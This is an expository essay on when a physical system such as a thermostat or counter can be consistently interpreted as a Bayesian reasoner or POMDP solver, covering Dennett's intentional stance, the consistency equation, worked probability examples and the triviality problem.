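# Interpreting Physical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners or POMDP Solvers, and the Triviality Problem

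## Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals

Interpreting a physical system as a reasoner means reading its internal states or behaviour as beliefs and goals. People do this informally with animals, machines and one another. Over the past decade, a small group of researchers in artificial life, cognitive science and mathematics has tried to do it formally, by writing down conditions under which such a reading is consistent with how the system works. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) state the old question behind this work, asking when it makes sense to say that a system is learning about its environment or trying to achieve a goal, rather than merely reacting to its surroundings.

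The household thermostat is the standard example in this debate. A very simple one stores its last temperature reading, either "cold" or "warm", and heats as long as the stored reading is "cold". An engineer can explain everything it does by describing the sensor, the memory and the switch. An observer can also say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it to be warm. One cannot tell from the wiring whether this second description is true, a convenient shorthand or a mistake.

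### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the question its best-known treatment. His article *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He distinguished, in that article and later work, three stances that a person can take towards an object to predict its behaviour.

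Someone who takes the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from its actual state and the laws of nature. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, where the laws of motion, gravitation and friction are enough for a very precise forecast. The method applies in principle to anything physical, but for a computer playing chess the calculation would be enormous, as Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* point out.

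The design stance predicts an object's behaviour from what the object is for, without considering its physics. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats Dennett's example of a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock and wakes on time without attending to how it works inside. Such a prediction holds only while the clock works as its makers intended.

Under the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals to ascribe to it, and predicts that it will act rationally given them. Most people play against a chess computer this way. They expect it to save its queen and don't think about its circuits. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes Dennett's remark that the player assumes the program is rational as well as free of malfunction. He also quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional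 system as any object towards which one can successfully adopt the intentional stance.

On a generous reading, a thermostat can be treated as if it had beliefs and goals. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* spells out such an explanation, in which the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it noticed that the room had fallen below 65 degrees, wanted it at exactly 65, and believed that closing the switch would bring it there. The essay compares this with an animal looking for food. The animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers them all, so saying that it wants food unifies facts that physiology leaves separate. The thermostat turns on the heat in response to one cue and through one mechanism, so saying that it wants a certain temperature adds little to a circuit diagram.

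Dennett takes the intentional stance because it yields good predictions. A later section discusses difficulties with that test. *True Believers* describes a deeper disagreement about what belief is. For the realist, having a particular belief is like carrying a particular virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can guess at more or less reliably. On the opposing view, which Dennett reluctantly calls interpretationism, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and the judgement depends partly on who is judging.

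### The as-if approach

Simon McGregor, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, turned the intentional stance into a formal programme in two papers, *A More Basic Version of Agency? As If!* (2016) and *The Bayesian Stance* (2017). McGregor compares a system's physical effects on its surroundings with the decisions that a theory of ideal rationality recommends. If the two roughly match for some choice of beliefs, goals and other cognitive parameters, the system is an as-if agent, but only relative to that theory and those parameters.

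The approach deliberately leaves open whether a system is "really" an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) explains why this is useful. Some authors, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in their artificial intelligence textbook, count even simple feedback devices such as thermostats as agents. Others, such as the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but lacks something that true agency requires. The paper likens this disagreement to current disputes about large language models. It argues that even if the sceptics are right, it is still worth having a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

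Two descriptions can therefore apply to the same system. A mechanistic description explains the behaviour by internal states and the rules that change them. In the other, an observer explains the behaviour by supposing that the system believes it is in a certain environment and has a goal there. McGregor and colleagues stress that these are two explanations of the same behaviour, not two types of system or two rival hypotheses.

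The observer's contribution is plainest in the choice of goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) discuss a thermostat that counts as good if it keeps the temperature between 19 and 25 °C. That range can't be measured as a physical property of the device, but someone has decided to treat the thermostat as having this goal. For a robot, that person may be the designer, who includes the goal in a specification. For an organism, it may be a biologist with a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. Virgo and colleagues consider the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible to be a real property of the system, so they don't conclude that every interpretation is acceptable. The interpretation itself, in their view, depends as much on the observer as on the system.

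Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are *consistent* with an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. Like most of this work, their approach does not use Dennett's test of predictive success. They concede that it requires full knowledge of what happens in the system physically, which is a strong assumption, but it makes the question a mathematical one with a definite answer.

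### Machines, probabilities and Bayes' rule

The formal work needs only a handful of notions. A *machine* is a system with internal states and inputs, plus a rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and the current input. Time runs in steps. A *Moore machine* has outputs as well, and its current state alone determines the output. The thermostat is a Moore machine with two states, two inputs (the readings) and two outputs:

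| Current state | Output | Next state if the reading is "cold" | Next state if the reading is "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | heat | cold | warm |
| warm | no heat | cold | warm |

The current state makes no difference to the next one. Whatever the thermostat stored before, the new reading overwrites it.

A *probability distribution* over a set of possible outcomes gives each of them a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Suppose the thermostat's sensor makes mistakes. If the room is cold, it reports "cold" with probability 0.75 and "warm" with probability 0.25; if the room is warm, the probabilities swap. A rule like this, which assigns a probability distribution to each case, is called a *Markov kernel*. The sensor's kernel doesn't specify how likely the room is to be cold. A machine's rule for changing state is also a kernel. The thermostat's rule gives probability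 1 to a single next state in each case, but a worn-out thermostat that failed to store one reading in ten would have a kernel with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence (the *prior*), P(s | h) for the probability of the evidence s if h is true, and P(s) for the overall probability of the evidence. The revised probability, or *posterior*, is then

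P(h | s) = P(h) × P(s | h) / P(s).

An observer who sees only the sensor's readings starts with a probability of 0.5 for a cold room and 0.5 for a warm one. The sensor then reads "cold". For a cold room, the prior times the likelihood of this reading is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and for a warm room it is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. These sum to 0.5, the overall probability of a "cold" reading, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.75 for cold and 0.25 for warm. If a second "cold" reading arrives and the room has not changed, the same steps raise the probability of a cold room to 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9.

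The room is a *hidden state*, meaning a state of the modelled world that the system observes only through noisy signals. Hidden states may change. Suppose the room stays as it is with probability 0.8 at each step and switches with probability 0.2. Our observer, which gives cold a probability of 0.75, first allows for a possible switch, which lowers this to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The second "cold" reading then raises it to about 0.85, compared with 0.9 for an unchanging room. Alternating between allowing for change and conditioning on the new observation is called *Bayesian filtering*.

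From here on, *model* means the probabilities, ascribed to the system by an observer, with which hidden states change and produce inputs. The model need not match the real environment. Virgo and colleagues emphasized this in 2021 because a reasoner can be consistent and still wrong, for instance after being moved to a place where its old inferences no longer hold.

### From internal states to behaviour

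The 2021 paper introduced the interpretation map, a function from a machine's internal states to probability distributions over hidden states. It requires these ascribed beliefs to change according to Bayes' rule whenever the machine receives an input. This interpretation ascribes beliefs but no goals. Biehl and Virgo added goals in 2022 using partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, which are decision problems with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards. In January 2025, McGregor, timorl and Virgo asked which beliefs and goals one can ascribe to a system from its outward behaviour alone; the mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). In August 2025, Virgo and colleagues revisited Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved a different version,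 in which an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Their result applies to deterministic systems in discrete time and represents beliefs as sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

### Existence, uniqueness and informativeness

Arguments about whether a thermostat has beliefs often fail to separate three questions: whether a consistent interpretation exists, whether it is the only one, and whether it is informative, meaning that it tells us something about the thermostat that would not be true of almost any system.

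Whether a consistent interpretation exists depends on the model the observer ascribes to the system. Suppose an observer ascribes to the thermostat the belief that the room never changes and that the sensor is right three times in four. The ascribed probability of "cold" should then be 0.75 after one "cold" reading and 0.9 after two. But the thermostat is in the same state after one "cold" reading as after two, so its states cannot represent these beliefs and the interpretation fails. The model in which the room stays as it is with probability 0.8 fails for the same reason. A model that does fit is one in which the room is cold or warm with equal probability at every step, whatever it was before. Old readings then carry no information about the present, so the probability of "cold" is always 0.75 after a "cold" reading and 0.25 after a "warm" one. Real rooms do not behave like this, but the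 interpretation only has to be consistent. As Virgo and colleagues noted in 2021, whether a given interpretation is consistent is in principle an empirical matter, because it depends on the rule by which the machine changes state, which can be measured.

This interpretation is not unique. The observer could instead have assumed a sensor that is right nine times in ten and read the state "cold" as a probability of 0.9, or assumed a perfect sensor and read the same state as certainty. No experiment on the thermostat's internal dynamics will decide between these readings. The 2021 paper leaves open the possibility that something outside the dynamics might, such as evidence that the designer intended one of them or that evolution selected for it. Goals add more possibilities, since a device that heats after "cold" readings may be there to keep people comfortable or to stop the pipes from freezing.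 The observer must also first decide which part of the world to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies. McGregor and colleagues regard this plurality as a strength of their approach, because they see both taking the intentional stance and how one applies it as choices. That seems right, though it means one cannot speak of *the* beliefs of a thermostat without naming an interpretation.

Most of the difficulty is in making an interpretation informative. Suppose the observer now takes the hidden state to be whether a lamp is on in the corridor, and the model makes the readings independent of the lamp. The probability that the lamp is on is 0.5 in both of the thermostat's states. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since irrelevant evidence should change nothing, but the same interpretation would be consistent for any other machine. The earlier interpretation, with a probability of 0.75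 in one state and 0.25 in the other, does exclude some machines. For example, a thermostat whose memory is stuck on "cold" does not satisfy it, because a "warm" reading should lower the probability but doesn't.

The *triviality problem* is the worry that nearly every system meets the conditions for having beliefs or goals, so that we learn little about a system from the fact that it meets them. Virgo and colleagues raise it about their own 2025 theorem, using the example of a doorstop, which achieves its goal merely by existing. The theorem allows an observer to ascribe a model to the doorstop, possibly a very complicated one, but the doorstop has only one state, so the ascribed belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective who searches for clues and eliminates suspects, and whose ascribed beliefs would track what the detective finds out. McGregor and colleagues go further and show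 that, in their framework, every system can be described in some way in terms of beliefs and goals. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet offer a way to tell which of the permissible ascriptions are better, although Dennett thought the intentional stance far more productive for some systems than for others.

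## Reading internal states as Bayesian beliefs

The thermostat's states could stand for graded beliefs about the room only under a model in which the room's state at each step does not depend on its past. This follows from a precise condition in the 2021 paper by Virgo and colleagues. The condition involves a physical machine, along with a model and an interpretation map that the observer supplies.

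The machine's kernel γ(y′ | y, s) is the probability that it moves to state y′ if it is in state y and receives input s. The model is also a kernel, κ(h′, s | h), which is the probability that a hidden state h turns into h′ and produces the input s in the same step. The interpretation map ψ gives the probability ψ(h | y) of h according to the belief ascribed to state y. Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with one chosen interpretation a *reasoner*, so the same machine can be several different reasoners.

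### The consistency equation

Suppose the machine is in state y. The ascribed belief and the model together fix how probable each combination of next hidden state and next input ought to be:

J(h′, s | y) = the sum, over every hidden state h, of ψ(h | y) × κ(h′, s | h).

Adding up J over all h′ gives E(s | y), the probability that the reasoner assigns to receiving s next. When the sets involved are discrete, the interpretation is consistent if the following holds for every y, s, y′ and h′:

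if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then J(h′, s | y) = E(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′).

The condition γ(y′ | y, s) > 0 limits the requirement to moves that the machine can make. The left side of the equation is the probability, before the input arrives, that the input will be s and the hidden state will become h′. The right side is the probability of that input multiplied by the probability of h′ after the machine has moved. In ordinary probability theory the two sides would always be equal, because the probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. The equation constrains a machine because the observer reads ψ(h′ | y′) off whatever state the machine ends up in, instead of calculating it from the evidence.

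Under the model that fitted the thermostat, the room is cold or warm with equal probability at each step, and the sensor is right three times in four. Whatever reading the thermostat has stored, the joint probability of a cold room and a "cold" reading is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the overall probability of a "cold" reading is 0.5. After such a reading the thermostat is in the state "cold", which stands for a probability of 0.75 that the room is cold. The equation holds because the overall probability of the reading times the probability the state stands for is 0.5 × 0.75, which is also 0.375. The other cases work the same way.

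Now suppose the observer keeps the same sensor but assumes that the room never changes. A thermostat in the state "cold" stays there when it reads "cold", so the reading must leave the belief attached to that state unchanged. This is possible only if the belief gives the room being cold a probability of 0 or 1. A "warm" reading can't change that probability either, and it moves the thermostat to the state "warm", so that state must carry the same belief. The observer can consistently describe the thermostat as certain that the room is cold, or as certain that it is warm, but in either case no reading ever changes its belief.

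In 2025, Virgo and colleagues drew the consistency condition as a square with two routes. Starting from an internal state, one can either read off the belief and then update it by Bayes' theorem, or let the machine change state and then read off the belief. An interpretation is consistent if both routes always lead to the same distribution.

Virgo and colleagues proved that if a deterministic machine's updates agree with Bayesian updating at every step, the belief attached to its final state is the one an ideal reasoner would reach by conditioning its initial beliefs on the entire sequence of inputs. They expect the same to be true of random machines. The proof relies on the fact that Bayesian updating gives the same result whether one takes in observations one at a time or all at once. *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* (2026) proves a version of this property, called Bayesian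 coherence, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

### What does not enter the equation

The full equation has γ(y′ | y, s) as a factor on both sides. If a transition is impossible, both sides are zero and the equation holds automatically. If it is possible, the factor cancels, whether it is 0.9 or 0.0001. The equation therefore depends on γ only through which states the machine can reach from which others under each input.

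This happens because Bayes' rule yields only one posterior for a given prior and input. If a machine in state y can respond to the same input by moving to either of two states, both must carry that posterior. For example, when the worn-out thermostat is in the state "warm" and reads "cold", it moves to "cold" nine times in ten and otherwise fails to store the reading and stays in "warm". The two states must therefore carry the same belief about the room, provided that the belief attached to "warm" gives a "cold" reading some positive probability. This remains true even if the thermostat is repaired so that it fails only once in a million readings. The interpretation with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 is possible again only if the thermostat can never fail.

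Each transition that an experimenter observes adds a constraint and may show that an interpretation is inconsistent. But no finite series of trials proves that an unobserved transition will never occur, so experiments can never fully confirm that an interpretation is consistent.

The equation contains only γ, κ and ψ, so it also leaves out the process that actually generates the inputs. A reasoner can therefore be consistent and still wrong. The modelled world can even have a different causal structure from the real one. For example, inputs may be independent of one another in the model when in reality each depends on the last.

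### Hidden states that never change

A *Bayesian inference interpretation* is the special case in which the hidden state stays fixed and the inputs are independent samples that depend on it. The hidden state then works like the unknown parameter of a statistical model, such as the bias of a coin. Write φ(s | h) for the probability of input s under hypothesis h. The consistency equation becomes

if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = E(s | y) × ψ(h | y′).

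This is Bayes' rule before dividing by the probability of the evidence. The left side is the prior times the likelihood, and the right side is that probability times the posterior.

This equation also arises in statistics, through conjugate priors. Updating beliefs about a continuous quantity would normally mean recalculating a whole curve after every data point. A *conjugate prior* is a family of distributions, each labelled by a few numbers, such that updating any member produces another member, so a computer only needs to update the labels. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents the definition of an interpretation as the inverse of this procedure. A statistician starts from a model and a family of priors and looks for the rule that updates the labels, whereas an interpreter starts from the rule by which a physical system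 changes state and asks whether any model and family of priors would make sense of it. Virgo and colleagues observe that every conjugate prior in the statistical literature is therefore also a deterministic machine with a consistent interpretation.

Their example is a machine that counts. Its state is a pair of positive whole numbers (i, j), and it has two inputs, +1 and −1. An input of +1 raises i by one and an input of −1 raises j by one. An observer can read this machine as estimating the bias of a coin whose tosses produce the inputs. Let h be the unknown probability of +1, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The state (i, j) then stands for a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible values of h whose height is proportional to

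h^(i−1) × (1 − h)^(j−1).

In the state (1, 1) the curve is flat and every bias is equally plausible. An input of +1 has likelihood h, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by h, which raises the first exponent by one. The new curve is the Beta distribution for (i + 1, j), the state the machine has moved to. An input of −1 multiplies the curve by 1 − h, which raises the second exponent by one. The remaining term in the equation, E, rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1 again. For an input of +1, E equals i / (i + j).

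After seven inputs of +1 and three of −1, a machine that started at (1, 1) is at (8, 4). The corresponding distribution has a mean of 8/12, or about 0.67, and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The state (80, 40) has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.04. The two counts represent the amount of evidence as well as the balance between +1 and −1 inputs.

The machine reaches (8, 4) whatever the order of those ten inputs. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) relates this to a general property called exchangeability. Someone who treats data as independent samples should draw the same conclusion from them in any order. If the same inputs in two different orders leave a machine in two different states, then any inference interpretation has to attach the same belief to both states, as long as the ascribed beliefs do not rule out one of the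 sequences. A thermostat that reads "cold" and then "warm" ends in a different state from one that reads "warm" and then "cold", which is another way to see why it is poorly suited to inferring the state of a room that never changes.

### One machine, many degrees of confidence

A simpler counter stores only the difference between the two counts. Its state is an integer k, which goes up by one with each input of +1 and down by one with each input of −1. Suppose the observer assumes that the inputs are tosses of one of two coins. The "plus coin" gives +1 with probability 0.75, and the "minus coin" gives +1 with probability 0.25. At k = 0 the two coins are equally probable.

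An input of +1 is three times as likely from the plus coin as from the minus coin, so it triples the odds in favour of the plus coin. An input of −1 divides those odds by three. Once +1 has come up k more times than −1, the odds are therefore 3^k to 1, and the probability of the plus coin is

3^k / (1 + 3^k).

At k = 1 this is 3/4, and at k = 2 it is 9/10. The consistency equation confirms the step from one to the other. The prior of 0.75 times the likelihood of 0.75 gives 0.5625. The overall probability of +1 is 0.5625 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 0.9 is again 0.5625. Had the input been −1, the left side would have been 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and the overall probability of the input 0.375. Since 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875, the machine is right to go back to k = 0, where the two coins are level. (The formula that Virgo and colleagues print for this machine contains a slip: its two probabilities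 sum to one half, and the probability of the plus coin falls as k rises. In their coin model for the machine with two counts, h is the chance of −1, which does not fit their Beta distribution.)

If the observer instead assumes more lopsided coins, which give +1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each input multiplies or divides the odds by nine, and the odds at k are 9^k to 1.

| Surplus k | Probability of the plus coin, coins of 0.75 and 0.25 | Probability of the plus coin, coins of 0.9 and 0.1 |
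|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

Both columns describe the same machine, and nothing in its dynamics favours one over the other. By choosing suitable coins, an observer can make k = 2 stand for any probability between 0.5 and 1. The observer could also start from uneven odds at k = 0, which would move the neutral point. In all these readings, the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount each time k goes up or down by one. The observer chooses the size of that step and the zero point, as with a temperature scale.

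This still excludes many interpretations. Suppose the two coins gave +1 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. An input of +1 followed by −1 returns the machine to its starting state, so it should leave the belief unchanged. But this sequence has probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 under the first coin and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the second, so Bayes' rule shifts the belief towards the fair coin. If the reasoner gives both coins some chance, the difference counter is consistent only with coins whose probabilities of +1 add up to 1, such as 0.75 and 0.25, or with two identical coins, in which case the inputs carry no information.

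The counter also illustrates how little the actual source of the inputs matters to the interpretation. If the inputs strictly alternate between +1 and −1, the ascribed probability of the plus coin alternates between 0.5 and 0.75 forever. A person would soon notice the pattern and realize that the inputs don't come from coin tosses. The interpretation still remains consistent, because the model treats the tosses as independent and the machine has no state in which to record the pattern.

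The two counts determine their difference, and Virgo and colleagues use this to apply the two-coin interpretation to the machine that stores both counts. In the state (8, 4), that machine represents a Beta distribution with a mean of about 0.67 under one interpretation, and a probability of 0.988 for the plus coin under another. In the state (5, 1), which has the same difference, the Beta mean is about 0.83 and the probability of the plus coin is still 0.988. The Beta interpretation cannot be applied to a machine that stores only the difference, because that machine is in the same state, 4, for both (8, 4) and (5, 1).

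### Subjectively impossible inputs

If E(s | y) is zero, then J(h′, s | y) is zero for every h′, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 whatever belief the next state carries. Virgo and colleagues call such an s a *subjectively impossible input*. The ascribed beliefs give it zero probability, although the real environment may well produce it. The textbook version of Bayes' rule would divide by zero here, leaving the posterior undefined. The machine still enters some state after the input, though, and the definition accepts whatever belief is already attached to that state.

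One example in the 2021 paper is a machine with three states. One can picture it as drawing balls from a bag with replacement, knowing that the balls are either all black or all white.

| State | Ascribed probability that the balls are black | Next state after a black ball | Next state after a white ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | 0.5 | black | white |
| black | 1 | black | random |
| white | 0 | random | white |

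In the undecided state, a black ball has probability 0.5, and the joint probability of a black ball and a black bag is also 0.5. The posterior probability of a black bag is therefore 1, as the state "black" requires. Further black balls leave this belief unchanged. In the state "black", a white ball has subjective probability 0, and if one is drawn the machine may jump at random to another state. The interpretation is consistent whatever the probabilities of those jumps, because the equation places no constraint on what follows such an input. Since all the machine's randomness comes after these inputs, it can be random and still have beliefs that vary from state to state.

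Virgo and colleagues compare the situation to logic, where any proposition follows from a contradiction. They describe their choice as the weakest assumption available and mention others that would lead to slightly different definitions. One could leave some states uninterpreted, add conditions that make the posterior meaningful even after an impossible input, or admit only models and beliefs under which such inputs never arise. In the later version of the theory, where beliefs are sets of possibilities, they kept the permissive rule.

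The choice matters even for the thermostat. Suppose the observer assumes an infallible sensor and a room that never changes, and interprets the two states as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. A "cold" reading in the state "cold" agrees with the ascribed belief. A "warm" reading in that state is subjectively impossible, so the definition allows any next state, including the switch to "warm" that occurs. The interpretation satisfies the definition, but the equation tests it only on steps when the thermostat's state doesn't change. This seems a weak basis for ascribing beliefs. An observer who wants a stronger test could measure how often the thermostat receives inputs that the ascribed beliefs rule out. The result depends on the environment, about which the definition makes no assumptions.

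### Machines with only constant beliefs

Some machines admit no interpretation in which beliefs change. Virgo and colleagues prove this for every discrete machine in which all transitions are possible, meaning that any state can follow any other under any input. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Pick any state y. The probabilities E(s | y) of all the inputs add up to 1, so at least one input s has a probability above zero.
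2. From y, under that input, the machine can move to every state y′. The consistency equation therefore applies to every y′.
3. Dividing by E(s | y) gives ψ(h′ | y′) = J(h′, s | y) / E(s | y).
4. The right-hand side does not depend on y′, so every state carries the same belief.

The argument uses only one starting state, so it is enough for the machine to have one state from which, for every input, it can move in one step to any state, including the one it is already in.

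The result bears on the triviality problem because it shows that an interpretation with changing beliefs is not available for every system. At least some transitions have to be impossible, which Virgo and colleagues call a fairly strong constraint, and it may be too strong. For example, a program might keep the difference count without error on a memory chip. If each bit has some tiny chance of flipping by accident, the chip can get from any state to any other in one step, so an accurate description of it allows only constant beliefs, while an idealised description that leaves out the accidents allows the two-coin reading. In 2025 Virgo and colleagues suggested that their models are probably best thought of as interpretations of a system's macroscopic "software" level. That would allow the two-coin reading of the chip, but the observer would also have to choose the level of description.

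The result does not apply to deterministic machines with more than one state, because a given state and input can lead to only one next state. Every deterministic machine has an interpretation in which the hidden world is a copy of the machine. Every machine, deterministic or not, also has an interpretation with only one hidden state, and so nothing to learn. A later section discusses both interpretations.

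### Exact updating and later versions

Any physical difference counter has a ceiling, say 1,000, where a further +1 leaves its state unchanged. The two-coin model calls for the odds to triple again at that step, but the belief can't change if the state doesn't. As with the thermostat in the unchanging room, only certainty is consistent with such a step, and every other state must then be certain too. Under an exact definition, the machine therefore can't be interpreted as uncertain about the coin under this model, however high the ceiling. Yet no one could ever detect the error from leaving the odds unchanged, because the ascribed probability of the plus coin at 1,000 already differs from 1 by only about one part in 10^477.

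Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their equation covers only exact updating in discrete time, by reasoners that receive inputs but never act. They expect similar equations for prediction, for smoothing (revising beliefs about past hidden states in light of later evidence), for approximate filtering, and for non-Bayesian theories of representation. In 2021 they could not say whether the free-energy principle, which deals with approximate inference in continuous time, has its own consistency equation.

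A looser, *possibilistic* version of the definition replaces probabilities with sets, so a belief is the set of hidden states that the reasoner has not ruled out. Baltieri and colleagues used this version to connect interpretations with the internal model principle from control theory. According to this principle, under suitable assumptions, a controller that succeeds against a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Here, a model is a simplified copy that stays in step with the original. Suppose a process cycles through four phases in a fixed order, and a controller alternates between "odd" and "even". An observer can read "odd" as the belief that the process is in phase 1 or 3, and "even" as the belief that it is in phase 2 or 4. Baltieri and colleagues proved that every model of this kind, for systems without inputs, yields a consistent interpretation. They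 point out that this is a simplistic kind of filtering, because the beliefs track the world without depending on any observations.

The good-regulator theorem of 2025 loosens the condition further by allowing a reasoner to forget. After an agent acts and receives an input, exact reasoning leaves some set of hidden states possible. Virgo and colleagues require the agent's next belief to include all of these states, but it may include more. Their justification is practical, since a reasoner may drop information that a task no longer requires. The looser condition accommodates machines with limited memory, but a belief that treats every hidden state as possible always satisfies it, so an observer can describe any machine as knowing nothing.

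Virgo's 2023 paper keeps the probabilities and gives a mathematical account of interpretation maps. From any model one can construct an ideal filter, a machine whose states are all the probability distributions over hidden states and which moves from prior to posterior with each observation. For the two coins, these states are the numbers from 0 to 1. The difference counter, whose belief is 0.5 at k = 0, occupies some of these points, including 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and whenever it changes state, it moves exactly as the ideal filter would from the same point. An interpretation map places a machine's states in the ideal filter so that this is always true. Virgo proves that finding such a map is equivalent to matching the machine with the modelled process directly. In a direct match, the probabilities must be the same whether one draws a hidden state at random from the current belief and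 then runs the modelled process for a step, or runs the machine for a step and then draws a hidden state.

The Kalman filter is a machine of this type that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The beliefs ascribed to it are bell curves, so it stores only an average and a variance, which measures spread, and it updates both exactly as the ideal filter prescribes. Suppose it estimates that an object is at position 10 with a variance of 4, and its model adds a variance of 1 for the object's drift, raising the total to 5. If a measurement with a noise variance of 5 then puts the object at 13, the filter weights the estimate and the measurement equally and moves to an average of 11.5 with a variance of 2.5.

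Virgo's version differs from the 2021 definition in two respects. First, the machine's next state is fixed once it has received its data, except in cases that have probability zero under its beliefs, whereas in the 2021 definition the next state could still be random. Second, the modelled process can have inputs, which the filter sees together with the resulting outputs. This describes a reasoner that acts on the world, because its actions are inputs to the process it is trying to follow. Virgo notes that people use a similar construction to solve partially observable Markov decision processes, turning a problem about hidden states into one about beliefs.

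## Reading a system as the solution to a decision problem

The consistency equation does not include outputs. Suppose someone wires a second thermostat backwards, so that it heats when its stored reading is "warm". It has the same states and transitions as the ordinary thermostat, so every interpretation of the ordinary one as a reasoner also fits the backwards one. To tell the two apart, an observer has to ascribe a goal. Biehl and Virgo do so with POMDPs, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.

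### Decision problems with hidden states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the subject with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes moves too far, fails to move when it tries to, or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It has to estimate where it is from its past actions and observations, then decide what to do. Occasionally the best action is one that mainly provides information, such as going to look for a landmark.

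A POMDP has five parts:

- a set of hidden states h;
- a set of actions a;
- a set of inputs s, which are all the agent observes;
- a model κ(h′, s | h, a), the probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input s;
- a reward r(h, a), a number for taking action a in hidden state h.

The model has the same form as before, except that the agent's actions can now affect the hidden state. The agent aims to maximize its expected total discounted reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by β^t and the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that β can also be interpreted as the probability that the run continues after each step.

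Since the agent can't see the hidden state, it bases its decisions on a *belief state*, a probability distribution b over the hidden states. In one example, a robot is in a row of four squares, and its goal is the third. It can recognise the goal, but the other squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is. At first it gives squares 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so it is probably at the eastern end.

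Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after action a and input s:

b′(h′) = J(h′, s | b, a) / E(s | b, a).

J and E are defined as in the consistency equation, except that the model now takes the action into account. The belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that an agent that has computed it correctly would learn nothing more about the present state of the world from a full record of its past actions and observations, so it can discard the record.

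What remains is to choose an action for each belief. Let V(b) be the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent with belief b can get from now on, and let R(b, a) be the immediate reward it expects from action a, averaged over b. V satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(b) = the maximum, over actions a, of R(b, a) + β × (the sum, over inputs s, of E(s | b, a) × V(b′)).

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the agent's next belief, averaged over the inputs it might receive. The value of the current belief is the value of the best action, and the *optimal policy* π* assigns the best action to each belief. The equation needs no separate term for information. If looking for a landmark would let the robot choose better later, the value of its next beliefs already includes that benefit.

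The solution therefore combines an ideal filter, which updates the belief, with the optimal policy, which chooses an action based on that belief. Together they form a Moore machine. Biehl and Virgo treat this machine as the clear case of a system with beliefs and a goal, and then ask which other machines should be described the same way.

### The definition

The states of a physical machine are usually voltages, stored readings or counts instead of probability distributions, so an observer must again supply an interpretation map ψ. By Biehl and Virgo's definition, a Moore machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP if there are a POMDP and an interpretation map such that:

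1. the beliefs ψ(y) that the map attaches to the machine's states y satisfy the consistency equation for the POMDP's model, where the action in each state is the machine's output in that state;
2. the output in every state y is the optimal action for the belief attached to it, or ω(y) = π*(ψ(y)), where ω(y) is the output.

The POMDP's inputs must be the machine's inputs, and its actions must be the machine's outputs. The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the pair of machine and POMDP an agent, so one machine can be part of several agents. Their definition doesn't depend on how the machine came to exist, whereas one by Kenton and colleagues (2022) does.

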